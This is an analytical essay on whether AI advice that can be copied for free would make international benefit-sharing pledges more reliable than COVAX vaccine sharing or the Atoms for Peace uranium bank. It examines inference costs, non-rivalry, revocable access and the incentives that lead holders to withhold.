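# Whether AI advice that can be copied for free would be shared more reliably than vaccines and nuclear materials

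## What was promised in past sharing schemes, and what ran out?

An AI advisor is an AI system that people use to answer questions. The AI safety literature calls a system that only answers questions an "oracle". Each of the strongest advisors has a holder, the company or state that controls it and decides who may use it. The UN's AI Advisory Body and some holders, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have called for the benefits of such systems to be shared across borders, as Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. A sharing pledge is a holder's public promise to give others access to a resource or its benefits.

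Pledges to share predate AI. Most covered physical goods, and the record is poor. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) describe the results of past international efforts as mixed and say they rarely evened out power imbalances. An AI advisor's answers differ from those goods in a way that looks important, because an existing answer can be copied at almost no cost. Some people therefore expect a promise to share AI advice to be easier to keep, while others think cost was never the main obstacle.

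Clare and colleagues separate three things a holder of AI could share: the inputs for building it (chips, data, trained staff), access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Chips and money can run out. The hope that free copying would make sharing more reliable applies only to access, and specifically to the answers the systems give.

### Two billion vaccine doses

COVAX was a joint purchasing scheme for COVID-19 vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine-funding alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) ran it, and the UN children's agency UNICEF handled deliveries. Countries pooled their orders, and donors paid for the doses of 92 lower-income economies, so that poorer countries would not have to depend on gifts. In September 2020 Gavi said the scheme's core aim was to have two billion doses available by the end of 2021.

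COVAX missed its 2021 target by a wide margin. According to Gavi's *Annual Progress Report 2021* (2022), about 1.2 billion doses became available to the scheme that year, and it delivered 946.6 million of them to 144 countries and territories. (UNICEF counts 958 million.) The original target was for doses available, and on that measure COVAX reached about 60% of it. On doses delivered, which most people would care about more, it reached 47%. The billionth dose arrived in Rwanda on 15 January 2022, according to UNICEF's *COVAX* (2022).

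As early as May 2021, WHO's *COVAX Joint Statement* warned of a shortfall of 190 million doses by the end of June because of the surge of infections in India. The Indian government had banned COVAX's key supplier, the Serum Institute of India, from exporting its vaccines, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine* (2022). By September the forecast for the year had dropped to 1.425 billion doses, according to CEPI's *Joint COVAX statement on Supply Forecast for 2021 and early 2022*. The actual supply fell short of even that forecast.

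COVAX ran short of finished, approved vaccine. It had bought 2.1 billion doses in advance, and by the end of 2021 manufacturers had made about 600 million of them available. Some of the remaining doses may not have been due that year, so the gap may somewhat overstate the failure. According to Gavi's breakdown by manufacturer, COVAX received none of the 714 million doses, a third of the total, that it had ordered of the vaccines developed by Novavax and the Chinese firm Clover. Johnson & Johnson had made available 4 million of the 200 million doses on its contract. These gaps match the reasons that Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, gave in DispatchLIVE's *Covax slashes vaccine delivery target* (2021): regulators had not yet approved the Novavax and Clover vaccines, and Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca had manufacturing problems.

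Berkley's list also included export restrictions and rich countries buying up the early supplies. These were government decisions rather than manufacturing faults, but governments made them because there was too little vaccine for everyone. A government that could make another dose for free would have had little reason to block its export.

The end of 2021 fits that reading. As supply grew, rich countries donated doses, which made up about half of the doses available to COVAX that year. COVAX delivered 323 million doses in December alone, roughly a third of the year's total.

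In a statement quoted by Health Policy Watch, WHO also blamed drug companies for not sharing licences, technology and know-how, which left manufacturing capacity idle. If WHO was right, part of the vaccine shortage came from companies withholding something they could have copied.

### A bank of uranium

The second pledge is much older, and its failure is harder to put down to shortage.

In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their stockpiles of uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. Fissile material is the kind of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in a reactor or in a bomb. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and allot it to peaceful uses, above all electricity for parts of the world that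 lacked it. The plan was also meant to keep the banked material out of weapons. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the fissile part of natural uranium, and offered to match whatever others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg. Almost none of it reached Vienna, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the official history by David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there until 1981. The agency never needed a store for nuclear material and never recruited the guards that its statute allowed for.

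The Soviet Union was short of uranium. Fischer calls its stock of fissile material "still scarce and precious" and thinks no inducement would have persuaded Moscow to part with much of it. Both the United States and the Soviet Union were also building warheads as fast as they could. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

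Nuclear power arrived much later than Eisenhower had assumed, so hardly any of the civilian customers the bank was meant to serve needed fuel. By 1957 there was a glut of the "presumed-to-be scarce" material, as Fischer recalled in *Looking back*, a short article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary. The bank would have had few customers even if it had been full.

The United States, which had promised nearly all of the uranium, supplied nuclear material to other countries directly instead of through the agency. By the end of 1959 it had signed separate nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Fischer notes that dealing directly with a supplier was simpler for the buyer and cost no more, and that the agency was slow to set up inspections. But he emphasizes the role of Congress. Many members wanted to decide for themselves who received American material, which a common bank would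 not have let them do, and to keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies.

COVAX ran out of the vaccines it had promised, whereas the IAEA's largest donor had the nuclear material but preferred to choose who got it.

### Rivalry, exclusion and advantage

Three terms from economics help to say what is different about an AI advisor's answers.

A thing is **non-rival** if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A cake recipe is non-rival because a cook can give it to a hundred neighbours and still have it. The cake itself is rival, as are vaccine doses and kilograms of uranium. An AI advisor's answer is non-rival once it exists, though somebody has to pay for the computing power to produce it the first time.

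A thing is **excludable** if its holder can keep others from using it. A film in a cinema is excludable because someone checks tickets at the door, but a firework display over a town is not. Whether a thing is excludable is independent of whether one person's use leaves less for others. A half-empty cinema can turn a person away even though admitting them would take nothing from the rest of the audience. Likewise, someone who runs an AI advisor on their own computers can refuse a user even when serving that user would take nothing from the others.

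**Positional value** is the part of a thing's value to its holder that exists only because rivals lack it. Suppose a student gets hold of tomorrow's exam questions, and whoever comes first in the exam will win a scholarship. Photocopying the questions for the whole class would cost pennies and leave the original intact, but it would destroy nearly all of the original's value to that student.

The positional value of an AI answer, meaning the value it has because others lack it, depends on the question. Advice on treating a rash is just as useful to a patient after other people have read it. Advice about which share is mispriced is worth very little to a trading firm once other traders have it. Advice on how to get into another state's computer networks also loses most of its value if it reaches that state, which could use it to fix the weakness.

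### Two arguments about AI answers

The hopeful argument, the one under test, runs like this:

1. Past sharing pledges broke because the thing promised was in short supply.
2. An AI advisor's answers can be copied without limit.
3. So a pledge to share them can be kept.

The opposing argument has the same shape:

1. Holders withhold valuable things in order to stay ahead of rivals.
2. Free copying does not change that.
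3. So a pledge to share AI answers is no safer than the earlier pledges.

Clare and colleagues raise the possibility that formal schemes for sharing AI will prove redundant, because companies looking for new users may spread cheap access on their own. They also warn that states may be reluctant to share models of strategic importance. Wiaterek and Snoeij lean towards the second view, arguing that governments tightly control the spread of AI because it has military as well as civilian uses.

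Both conclusions are stronger than their premises support. In the hopeful argument, the weak word is "can", because abundance makes it possible to keep a pledge but doesn't ensure that the holder will. The first premise is also shaky as history, since it fits COVAX fairly well but the uranium bank badly. In the opposing argument, "no safer" is too strong. If shortage broke some of the earlier pledges, ending the shortage should help at least a little, however much holders care about staying ahead.

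The disagreement is mostly about how often rivalry alone breaks a pledge, and some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose shortage and rivalry can each break a pledge independently, and shortage does so half the time. If rivalry breaks one pledge in ten, holders keep 45% of their pledges when both threats are present and 90% once free copying removes shortage. If rivalry breaks eight in ten, the figures are 10% and 20%. Free copying doubles the share of pledges kept in both cases, but only in the first would anyone want to rely on the promise.

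It is doubtful that the two causes are independent, and the two cases give conflicting evidence about how they are related. With COVAX, shortage seems to have caused much of the withholding, which eased as supply grew. If that is typical, free copying should help more than the toy numbers indicate. With the uranium bank, however, the United States kept choosing its recipients during a glut.

Neither case can settle the matter, because vaccine doses and uranium are both rival goods. When a holder keeps back something that might run out, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the holder is being prudent about supply or trying to stay ahead. Testing the two arguments requires cases in which the holder could have copied the thing and kept the original, such as knowledge of how to build reactors and bombs, vaccine recipes and, most recently, access to the strongest AI models. If the hopeful argument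 is right, holders share these much more readily than goods. The opposing argument implies that they withhold them just as firmly, and most firmly from their closest rivals.

A refusal to share would not by itself prove the opposing argument, though, because holders have motives other than protecting an advantage. Some want to be paid, and they will sell to anyone who meets their price, even a rival whom a holder protecting an advantage would refuse at any price. Others fear misuse, and they should refuse a reckless friend as readily as a competitor. Who gets refused, and whether money would have changed the answer, is therefore better evidence than the number of refusals. With nuclear knowledge and powerful AI, this evidence will often be hard to interpret, because the rival a state wants to stay ahead of is usually also the one whose misuse it fears most.

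## Which parts of an AI advisor can be copied for nothing?

The hopeful argument depends on people being able to copy an AI advisor's answers without limit. They can do this with existing answers, but a government promised AI advice will probably expect to ask its own questions, and nobody can copy an answer that does not exist yet. The premise therefore needs to be checked separately for the advisor's finished answers, the model behind them, and the capacity to answer new questions.

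A finished answer is usually a few pages of text. Sending it to one more reader costs a fraction of a cent.

The model is also a file of weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about a trillion weights. They take up 500 gigabytes in the compressed form that the research group Epoch AI used in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), and they fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

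Answering a new question takes inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model. This capacity can't be copied because it depends on chips and electricity.

### How capacity fills up

Even so, one user's question doesn't always leave less for the next user. To write each token (a word or piece of a word), the chips have to move the model's weights from memory into their processors, and a single pass can serve many users at once. Epoch AI calculated the effect for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6. In the idealised version of the calculation, a rack with one user produces a 1,000-token answer in about 0.87 seconds. With 869 users, everyone has an answer in about 1.3 seconds, so sharing the rack with 868 other people delays the first user's answer by less than half a second.

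After that the processors have no slack and capacity becomes rival, meaning that each new user slows everyone else down. With twice as many users, the wait doubles to 2.6 seconds. Longer inputs lower the limit. These figures assume that each question comes with 8,000 tokens of material to read, and at 25,000 tokens the rack is full at 130 users.

### A thousand questions from 190 governments

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a hard question takes $1,000 of computing to answer. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's current price list, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million tokens of output, so $1,000 would buy 25 million tokens, or around 200 books' worth of text. (Nearly all of it would be working that nobody reads. A short reply to a simple question costs a few cents.)

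Once an answer has been produced for $1,000, 190 governments can have it for a few cents more. But if each government asks 1,000 such questions of its own, the total cost is 190 × 1,000 × $1,000, or $190 million. Free copying saves nothing in that case because no two governments need the same answer.

The actual cost would lie somewhere in between, because governments would often ask the same questions. If 600 of each government's 1,000 questions were common to all of them, only 76,600 different questions would need answers instead of 190,000, and the cost would fall to $76.6 million. Questions about treating malaria probably overlap a good deal, while questions about a country's own budget or border dispute probably overlap very little.

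Even the full $190 million is not much for a large holder. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the whole scheme would cost about 2% of that. It also wouldn't strain the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6. The lower figure is for the long inputs typical of AI agents, models that work through a task on their own using tools. At that rate, the chips could answer all 190,000 questions in less than three hours. No single company has all of those chips, and the strongest models may well need more computing per token than Kimi does, but a pledge of this size looks affordable.

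If the lower figure were split equally, a pledge to everyone on earth would give each person about 150,000 tokens per month. At that rate, a person would need almost 14 years to save up for one $1,000 question.

### Shortage or glut?

It is harder to say whether capacity is full. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage soon. It estimated that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the tokens processed by Google and other providers were growing about tenfold. In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found faster growth in the capacity to run agents. That growth was well above the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power, but still less than half the growth in tokens processed.

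The tenfold figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, though. It counts tokens that companies processed, so there was capacity for them, perhaps through switching to smaller models. A glut of chips is also possible. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, and they were unsure whether there would be enough work for that many agents. For now the shortage seems real, since Epoch AI reported in *AI chips* in November 2026 that demand for the chips still exceeded supply.

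OpenAI's prices also suggest that capacity is tight at some times and idle at others. A customer who can wait up to eight hours for a GPT-6.2 Astra answer pays 40% less than the standard rate, and one who wants the fastest service pays three times as much. Some of the difference probably reflects the higher cost of speed, since fewer users can share each pass through the weights. A holder could keep a modest pledge cheaply by serving its recipients when capacity is idle. During a shortage, however, those recipients would compete with customers who pay full price, much as COVAX competed with rich countries for early vaccine doses.

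Waiting also makes answers of the same quality cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold per year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents per question. Test scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, but if the trend holds, waiting a year would cut the cost of the $190 million scheme to about $15 million for answers of the same quality.

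So the cost of a pledge depends heavily on whether it covers the best answers available or last year's best. Last year's best may be good enough for medical advice, but it is less likely to be enough for a government defending its networks against attackers who have the newest model.

### A proof that cost millions

Producing something once can be expensive even if every later copy is free. Economists call the initial expense the first-copy cost, and a mathematical proof that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026 illustrates it unusually clearly.

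The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and OpenAI's system proved that the breakdown can happen. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once reached the result in 88 hours and used roughly 130 billion output tokens.

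Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) roughly estimated from public prices that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million, at GPT-6 Astra's rate of $50 per million tokens. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual costs may have been quite different, because the agents ran an unreleased model.

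More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI reported only one other solution, to a related question about fluids without viscosity. A company that sells answers also has to recover the cost of its failed attempts.

The copies, however, are free. OpenAI put the paper online along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A mathematician anywhere can download the result and confirm it without trusting OpenAI, which isn't possible with most advice.

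Holders may not publish other answers that cost millions, because OpenAI had particular reasons to publish this one. The proof had no obvious commercial buyer, OpenAI did not intend to claim the prize, and it wanted to show the world how fast its models were improving. It also gave away only the proof, keeping the weights of the model that found it and the capacity to run that model.

### Who pays for the first copy

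The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in a 1962 essay on invention that the best price for information is zero, because one more user costs nothing, but that nobody has a commercial reason to produce it at that price. Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth around the same feature of information in 1990. Competition pushes the price of a design down towards the cost of copying it, so a firm can recover what it spent on developing the design only if it can stop some people from using it without paying.

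A company could recover the cost of the $6.5 million proof by charging 190 governments about $34,000 each, but only if the first buyer doesn't forward the file to the other 189. Arrow noticed that buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it.

AI companies mostly charge for generating an answer rather than for the answer itself. Customers pay for each token whether or not the answer is useful, and the company loses little if they pass it on. This should make finished answers fairly easy to share, at least financially.

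The first copy of the weights, however, costs as much as training the model. The full version of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), cites estimates of $78 million for the computing that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. If a company published its weights, any firm with enough chips could run the model and charge only for running it, while the developer would still have to cover the cost of training. A holder therefore has a commercial reason to keep its weights private even if it has no rival to fear. A donor could solve this problem by paying the holder to share, just as donors paid for the doses COVAX sent to lower-income economies.

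### Running a downloaded model

Some companies do publish their weights (a later section explains why), but a country that downloads such a model still has to run it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes open weights on their own as "inert", because most people lack the chips, money and engineers to use them.

Tan and colleagues classify the strongest models as "impure public goods". A pure public good is both non-rival and non-excludable, like a firework display over a town. An impure one falls short in some respect, and AI models do so because they are useful only in combination with something private. Tan and colleagues compare them to a library whose books are free to all, but which is so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. The books are still a public good, but only people who can afford a guide can make use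 of them.

"Inert" is fair for most individuals, but it seems too strong for a government. The figures in Epoch AI's calculation imply that three of the chips in Nvidia's rack have enough memory to hold Kimi K2.6, with a little to spare. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A full rack would probably cost a few million dollars, and it could work through one government's 1,000 hard questions in 17 hours to a month, depending on input length. Many governments could afford that, if they could find the engineers and buy the chips.

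Buying the computing hardware may be the harder part. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

### What a holder can take back

Published answers and downloaded model weights cannot be recalled, just as a donor cannot recall a vaccine dose once it has reached a clinic abroad. Meta's licence for its Llama models allows the company to revoke it, as Tan and colleagues point out, but doing so wouldn't delete copies already downloaded. The threat of revocation would worry a company that could be sued more than it would worry a government.

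With hosted access, the model stays on its owner's computers, which accept or refuse each request as it arrives, so the owner can end access within hours by changing a setting. Anthropic's customers lost access to its two strongest models in June 2026, when a US government order led the company to withdraw them. The owner can also reduce access without ending it. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 Google allowed free users of one of its models 50 requests a day through its programming interface, and nothing technical would have stopped it from cutting that to five.

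The holder can fulfill a promise to publish an answer by publishing it once, but has to keep a promise of hosted access every day, including when chips are scarce or relations between the two countries are bad. Recipients could partly protect themselves by asking their most important questions early and storing the answers. That works for questions they can foresee, such as how to treat a known disease, but not for a new outbreak, when they would need the advisor most.

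Revocability also benefits recipients. A holder takes less risk in granting access if it can cut off users who turn out to be dangerous, so it may offer hosted access to countries it would never trust with the weights.

These differences cut across the division into inputs, access and money that Dennis and colleagues use.

| Approach | What the recipient gets | Does it leave less for others? | Can the holder take it back? |
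|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips | Yes | Not once delivered |
| Inputs | Computing time in the holder's data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs | Data and training methods | No | Not once published |
| Access | Hosted access | Only when capacity is full | Yes |
| Access | Open weights | No, but running them takes chips | Not once downloaded |
| Access | Finished answers | No | Not once published |
| Money | Grants or dividends | Yes | Not once paid |

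Dennis and colleagues' scheme does not list finished answers separately. Apart from support for open models, most of their proposals for sharing access would make hosted systems cheaper to use, through more efficient computing, government subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries. There is a good case for this. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription came to at least 20% of the average annual income in a low-income country. But subsidies and discounts pay for capacity, so pledges of this kind resemble COVAX more than the phrase "free copying" suggests. They also depend on infrastructure that no AI company controls. In 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online.

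Dennis and colleagues say an advantage of cloud computing is that the provider can adjust or withdraw it as needed. They also warn that powerful states could use shared AI to pressure the countries that receive it. A holder that can withdraw access at will is well placed to apply such pressure.

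## Why might free copying make sharing easy?

Passing on a finished AI answer costs a fraction of a cent, and a large holder could afford to supply a modest number of new ones. There are three reasons to expect that holders would share. First, withholding something so cheap looks wasteful, and perhaps wrong. Second, AI may make the world so much richer that shares are no longer worth fighting over. Third, a government that can help foreigners without making its own citizens wait should face less opposition at home.

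### One more family tuning in

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson made non-rivalry the defining feature of a public good. Four years later he applied the idea to pay television, when American regulators were deciding whether to let broadcasters scramble their programmes and charge viewers to unscramble them. Samuelson argued that television would still be a public good even if broadcasters could exclude people who didn't pay, because the cost of one more family tuning in would still be "literally zero". He therefore saw no reason to exclude a family that would enjoy the programme.

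A password on an AI service keeps out people who don't pay, just as the scrambler does. Suppose a company charges $100 for an answer it already has, and the answer would be worth $50 to a rural clinic. The clinic won't buy it, so the company earns nothing from the clinic, and the clinic misses out on a $50 benefit that would have cost nobody anything to provide. By Samuelson's reasoning, the company shouldn't exclude the clinic just because it can.

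This assumes that the answer already exists. Minasian (1963), in *The Case of a Pure Public Good*, pointed out that a channel that broadcast nothing but beeps would be acceptable under Samuelson's rule, as long as tuning in was free. The rule would also be a reason not to open a second channel, since everyone could watch the first at no extra cost. The way people pay for television determines which programmes get made. In the early 1960s advertisers paid, and American networks dropped programmes with 15 to 25 million viewers because a show needed about 30 million to make a profit. Minasian thought it quite possible that those viewers would have paid ten cents each to keep the programmes.

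The same problem arises with AI, because a company that earns nothing from poor countries has little commercial reason to train its next advisor in their languages or on their diseases. This is a good argument against making everything free for everyone, but a much weaker one against free access for people who would never have paid. The clinic brings in no revenue whether the company excludes it or lets it in. The company loses money only if the clinic passes the answer to paying customers, or if those customers start demanding the same terms.

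### A duty to help when it costs little

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, turn the complaint about waste into a moral duty. If people can achieve something extraordinarily good "at little or minor cost" to themselves, they ought to do it. Developers of advanced technology are often in that position, so it would be wrong of them not to spread the benefits widely. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which is itself a holder.)

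They chose this principle because it requires less of people than act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever has the best overall results. Many philosophers reject that theory as too demanding. The minor-cost duty also covers more cases than a claim based on human rights, which no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

Their paper opens with two inventions, one shared freely and the other kept secret. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, which halved the rate of injury in car accidents. Volvo filed an "open" patent that let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them under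 drapes during operations to protect their business. They kept the secret for more than a century, until a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated a similar instrument in 1723. Within a decade, forceps were part of standard medical practice.

Both designs were non-rival, so ease of copying can't explain why Volvo shared its seat belt and the Chamberlens didn't share their forceps. A likelier explanation is that exclusivity was worth more to the Chamberlens. Volvo could sell its cars without exclusive use of the belt, whereas the forceps gave the Chamberlens an edge over every other practitioner in London. Similarly, an AI company would lose little by sharing most single answers, but would give up more of its advantage over competitors by sharing the model that produces them.

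Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider several objections to the minor-cost duty. One is that advanced AI takes so much money and effort to build that the cost may not be minor. Some philosophers also doubt that helping is a duty, rather than admirable but optional. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that cost should be measured against the good it achieves, and that most of the costs look small by this standard. They add that morality sometimes requires real sacrifice, and that well-designed institutions could spread the benefits and still give inventors a fair return.

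The reply about relative cost weakens much of the principle's appeal. People accept a duty to do great good at minor cost largely because the cost is minor to the person who bears it. If $10 billion counts as minor whenever the benefit is large enough, the duty becomes nearly as demanding as the theory it was meant to replace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some accounts of morality treat absolute cost as always relevant, and they also rely on four other arguments.

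Sharing a finished answer costs the holder little even in absolute terms, because the holder has already paid to produce the first copy. The duty to share existing answers therefore seems strong, unless sharing them also loses the holder an advantage over a rival. The duty is weaker for the next model, which nobody has paid for yet. Holders can also ignore the duty, even when sharing would cost them little.

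### Half of a much larger total

Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, argues that great abundance would remove much of the reason to fight over shares. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler compared a future in which total resources grow by half with one in which they grow a thousandfold. (The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In a Pareto improvement somebody gains and nobody loses.)

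Suppose two parties start with 50 units each. If the total grows from 100 to 150 and one party takes 90% of it, the other drops from 50 units to 15. If the total grows to 100,000 and one party takes 90%, the other still gets 10,000, which is 200 times what it had.

Growth alone doesn't give a greedy party enough reason to cooperate. If resources grow tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, a peaceful half is 500 units, while winning a fight for 90% of today's resources yields only 90. But a greedy party would rather have 90% of the 1,000. Drexler's case for cooperation therefore also needs the premises that extra resources are worth less and less to those who already have a lot, and that a fight could destroy the growth.

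For the first of these, Drexler uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The table shows the chance of winning above which a party does better by fighting than by accepting an equal split. It assumes that the winner takes 90% of the total, and that a party that loses the fight ends up with 10 units because the growth never happens. For a total of 1,000, the break-even chance under logarithmic utility is log(500/10) ÷ log(900/10), or 87%.

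| Total to divide | Equal share | Winner's share | Chance needed if every doubling is worth the same | Chance needed if every unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 73% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 87% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 94% | 56% |

Abundance makes fighting a worse bet, but most of this effect depends on assuming that parties value resources logarithmically. For a party that values every unit equally, a thousandfold increase in resources raises the chance of winning needed to make fighting worthwhile only from 50% to 56%.

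The risk to growth matters just as much. If the loser of a fight still received a tenth of the enlarged total, the chance of winning needed to justify fighting under logarithmic utility would be 73% however large the total became, because 90% is always 1.8 times as much as 50%. Drexler recognises the difficulty in a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He notes in a footnote that most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, a difference the logarithmic formula fails to capture. He also counts global destruction among the possible costs of conflict.

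One of the two remaining assumptions is that the parties care about how much they have rather than how much more they have than others. Drexler thinks great wealth would weaken the desire for status, because the rich could stay relatively rich while everyone lived well. But he calls the desire for power over others "problematic".

The other is that neither party can turn a lead into control of the whole. A promise of 500 units will not reassure a state that expects its rival to do this, since the rival could later take them. In the essay, Drexler says that defences can keep a poorer party safe from a richer one, but leaves the full case for another occasion. In a later summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that abundance "doesn't address security" and that states would also need working defences and ways to verify that nobody is preparing to strike.

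A lead in AI might grow very large. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two economies competing over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can), one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Across 4,000 simulated runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of cases, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. The two economies tended back towards balance in only 20% to 24% of cases. If a leader 100 times richer invested a tenth of its income in hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that investment.

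These percentages make it hard to assume that a lead will stay harmless. They are not forecasts, because Sytsma deliberately drew the model's inputs from very wide ranges, and a huge income gap isn't the same as control.

Drexler's argument also applies less well to weak countries. A powerful holder compromises because a fight might go badly, and most countries could not put up much of a fight. Abundance helps them mainly by making it easier for the holder to be generous. If the world's resources grew a thousandfold, 1% of the new total would be ten times everything that exists today. A holder could give that away and hardly notice, but it might choose not to.

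Free copying is only a secondary part of the argument. Drexler's examples concern resources that people have to divide, and the 2024 essay mentions that non-rival information goods would also reduce conflict. AI advice would help mainly by making other things plentiful.

### Nobody at home has to wait

When India banned vaccine exports in 2021, every dose it kept could go to someone in India. Governments that bought up early supplies could similarly tell voters that those doses would protect people at home. A government couldn't justify withholding a finished AI answer this way, because sharing a copy takes nothing from its own citizens.

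This seems right for finished answers, and it removes one of the main pressures that diverted vaccine doses. But when computing capacity is full, foreign users who request new answers make others wait longer.

This queue would usually do less harm than the one for vaccines, though. Suppose a holder with no spare capacity sets aside 2% of it for foreign governments. It can spread the loss so that everyone else's work takes about 2% longer, which few people would notice. A health ministry that gives away 2% of its doses leaves particular citizens unvaccinated until the next delivery, and some of them may die in the meantime. But if a holder pledged half its capacity, everyone else's work would take twice as long.

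Sharing would be tested most in an emergency when many countries need help at once. In a pandemic, they would ask many of the same questions about the same virus, so one good answer could serve them all. But in a wave of cyberattacks, each government would need to check its own networks, and the government of the country that holds the AI would probably want every available chip to check its own. It would then face domestic pressure much like the pressure in 2021 to keep vaccines at home.

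### What the access proposals rely on

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. The proposal is partly modelled on Gavi, which helped run COVAX, and on a nuclear fuel bank that the IAEA set up long after Eisenhower's plan had failed.

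Part of their case is close to Samuelson's. Private companies may set prices that shut out people who would benefit, and may neglect languages and needs that bring in little money. The Collaborative would pool money from its members to fill these gaps. This also partly answers Minasian's objection, because somebody would pay for what poorer countries need.

More speculatively, Ho and colleagues propose offering access as a reward to states that agree to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. As in Drexler's argument, each state gives up some freedom of action for a share in something larger. But the reward works only if the Collaborative can withhold access from states that don't join, so publishing the model's weights would ruin the proposal.

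Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the systems most useful to members could also be the most dangerous if misused, so the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use them for non-peaceful ends. They also question whether it would help poor countries more than other kinds of development aid, since many of these countries lack the infrastructure and training to use the systems.

Other proposals would share money instead, and free copying doesn't make those promises easier to keep. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention the global fund for AI that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for, and a "Windfall Trust" that would pay out part of AI's profits for the benefit of everyone alive.

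*Sharing the AI Windfall* is an essay on what the United States could offer other countries in return for cooperation on AI safety. It mostly recommends "benefit-sharing", which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, rather than "power-sharing", which shifts power towards the recipient. Its suggestions include models one to three generations behind the best, models built for a single purpose such as healthcare, and access that the United States could monitor, slow down or cut off. They don't include unmonitored access to the strongest models, although copying those would cost hardly more than copying last year's.

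## Why would anyone withhold something that costs nothing to copy?

A holder that shares only its older models isn't trying to save on copying. It is weighing other things, and a simple rule sets them out. A holder shares an answer with a particular recipient when

**b > c + p + d**

- **b** is what the holder gains from the recipient having the answer, such as payment, goodwill, or less disease arriving from abroad.
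- **c** is the cost of supplying it.
- **p** is the positional value lost when a rival gets the answer too.
- **d** is the expected harm from misuse, either by the recipient or by someone the answer leaks to. It equals the chance of misuse times the damage, so far as the holder cares about that damage.

Free copying removes only c, the cost of supply, so it changes the holder's decision only when b is larger than p + d but smaller than c + p + d. If p + d is 30 and c is 20, free copying matters only when b is between 30 and 50. The holder would refuse below that range and share above it, whether or not copying is free.

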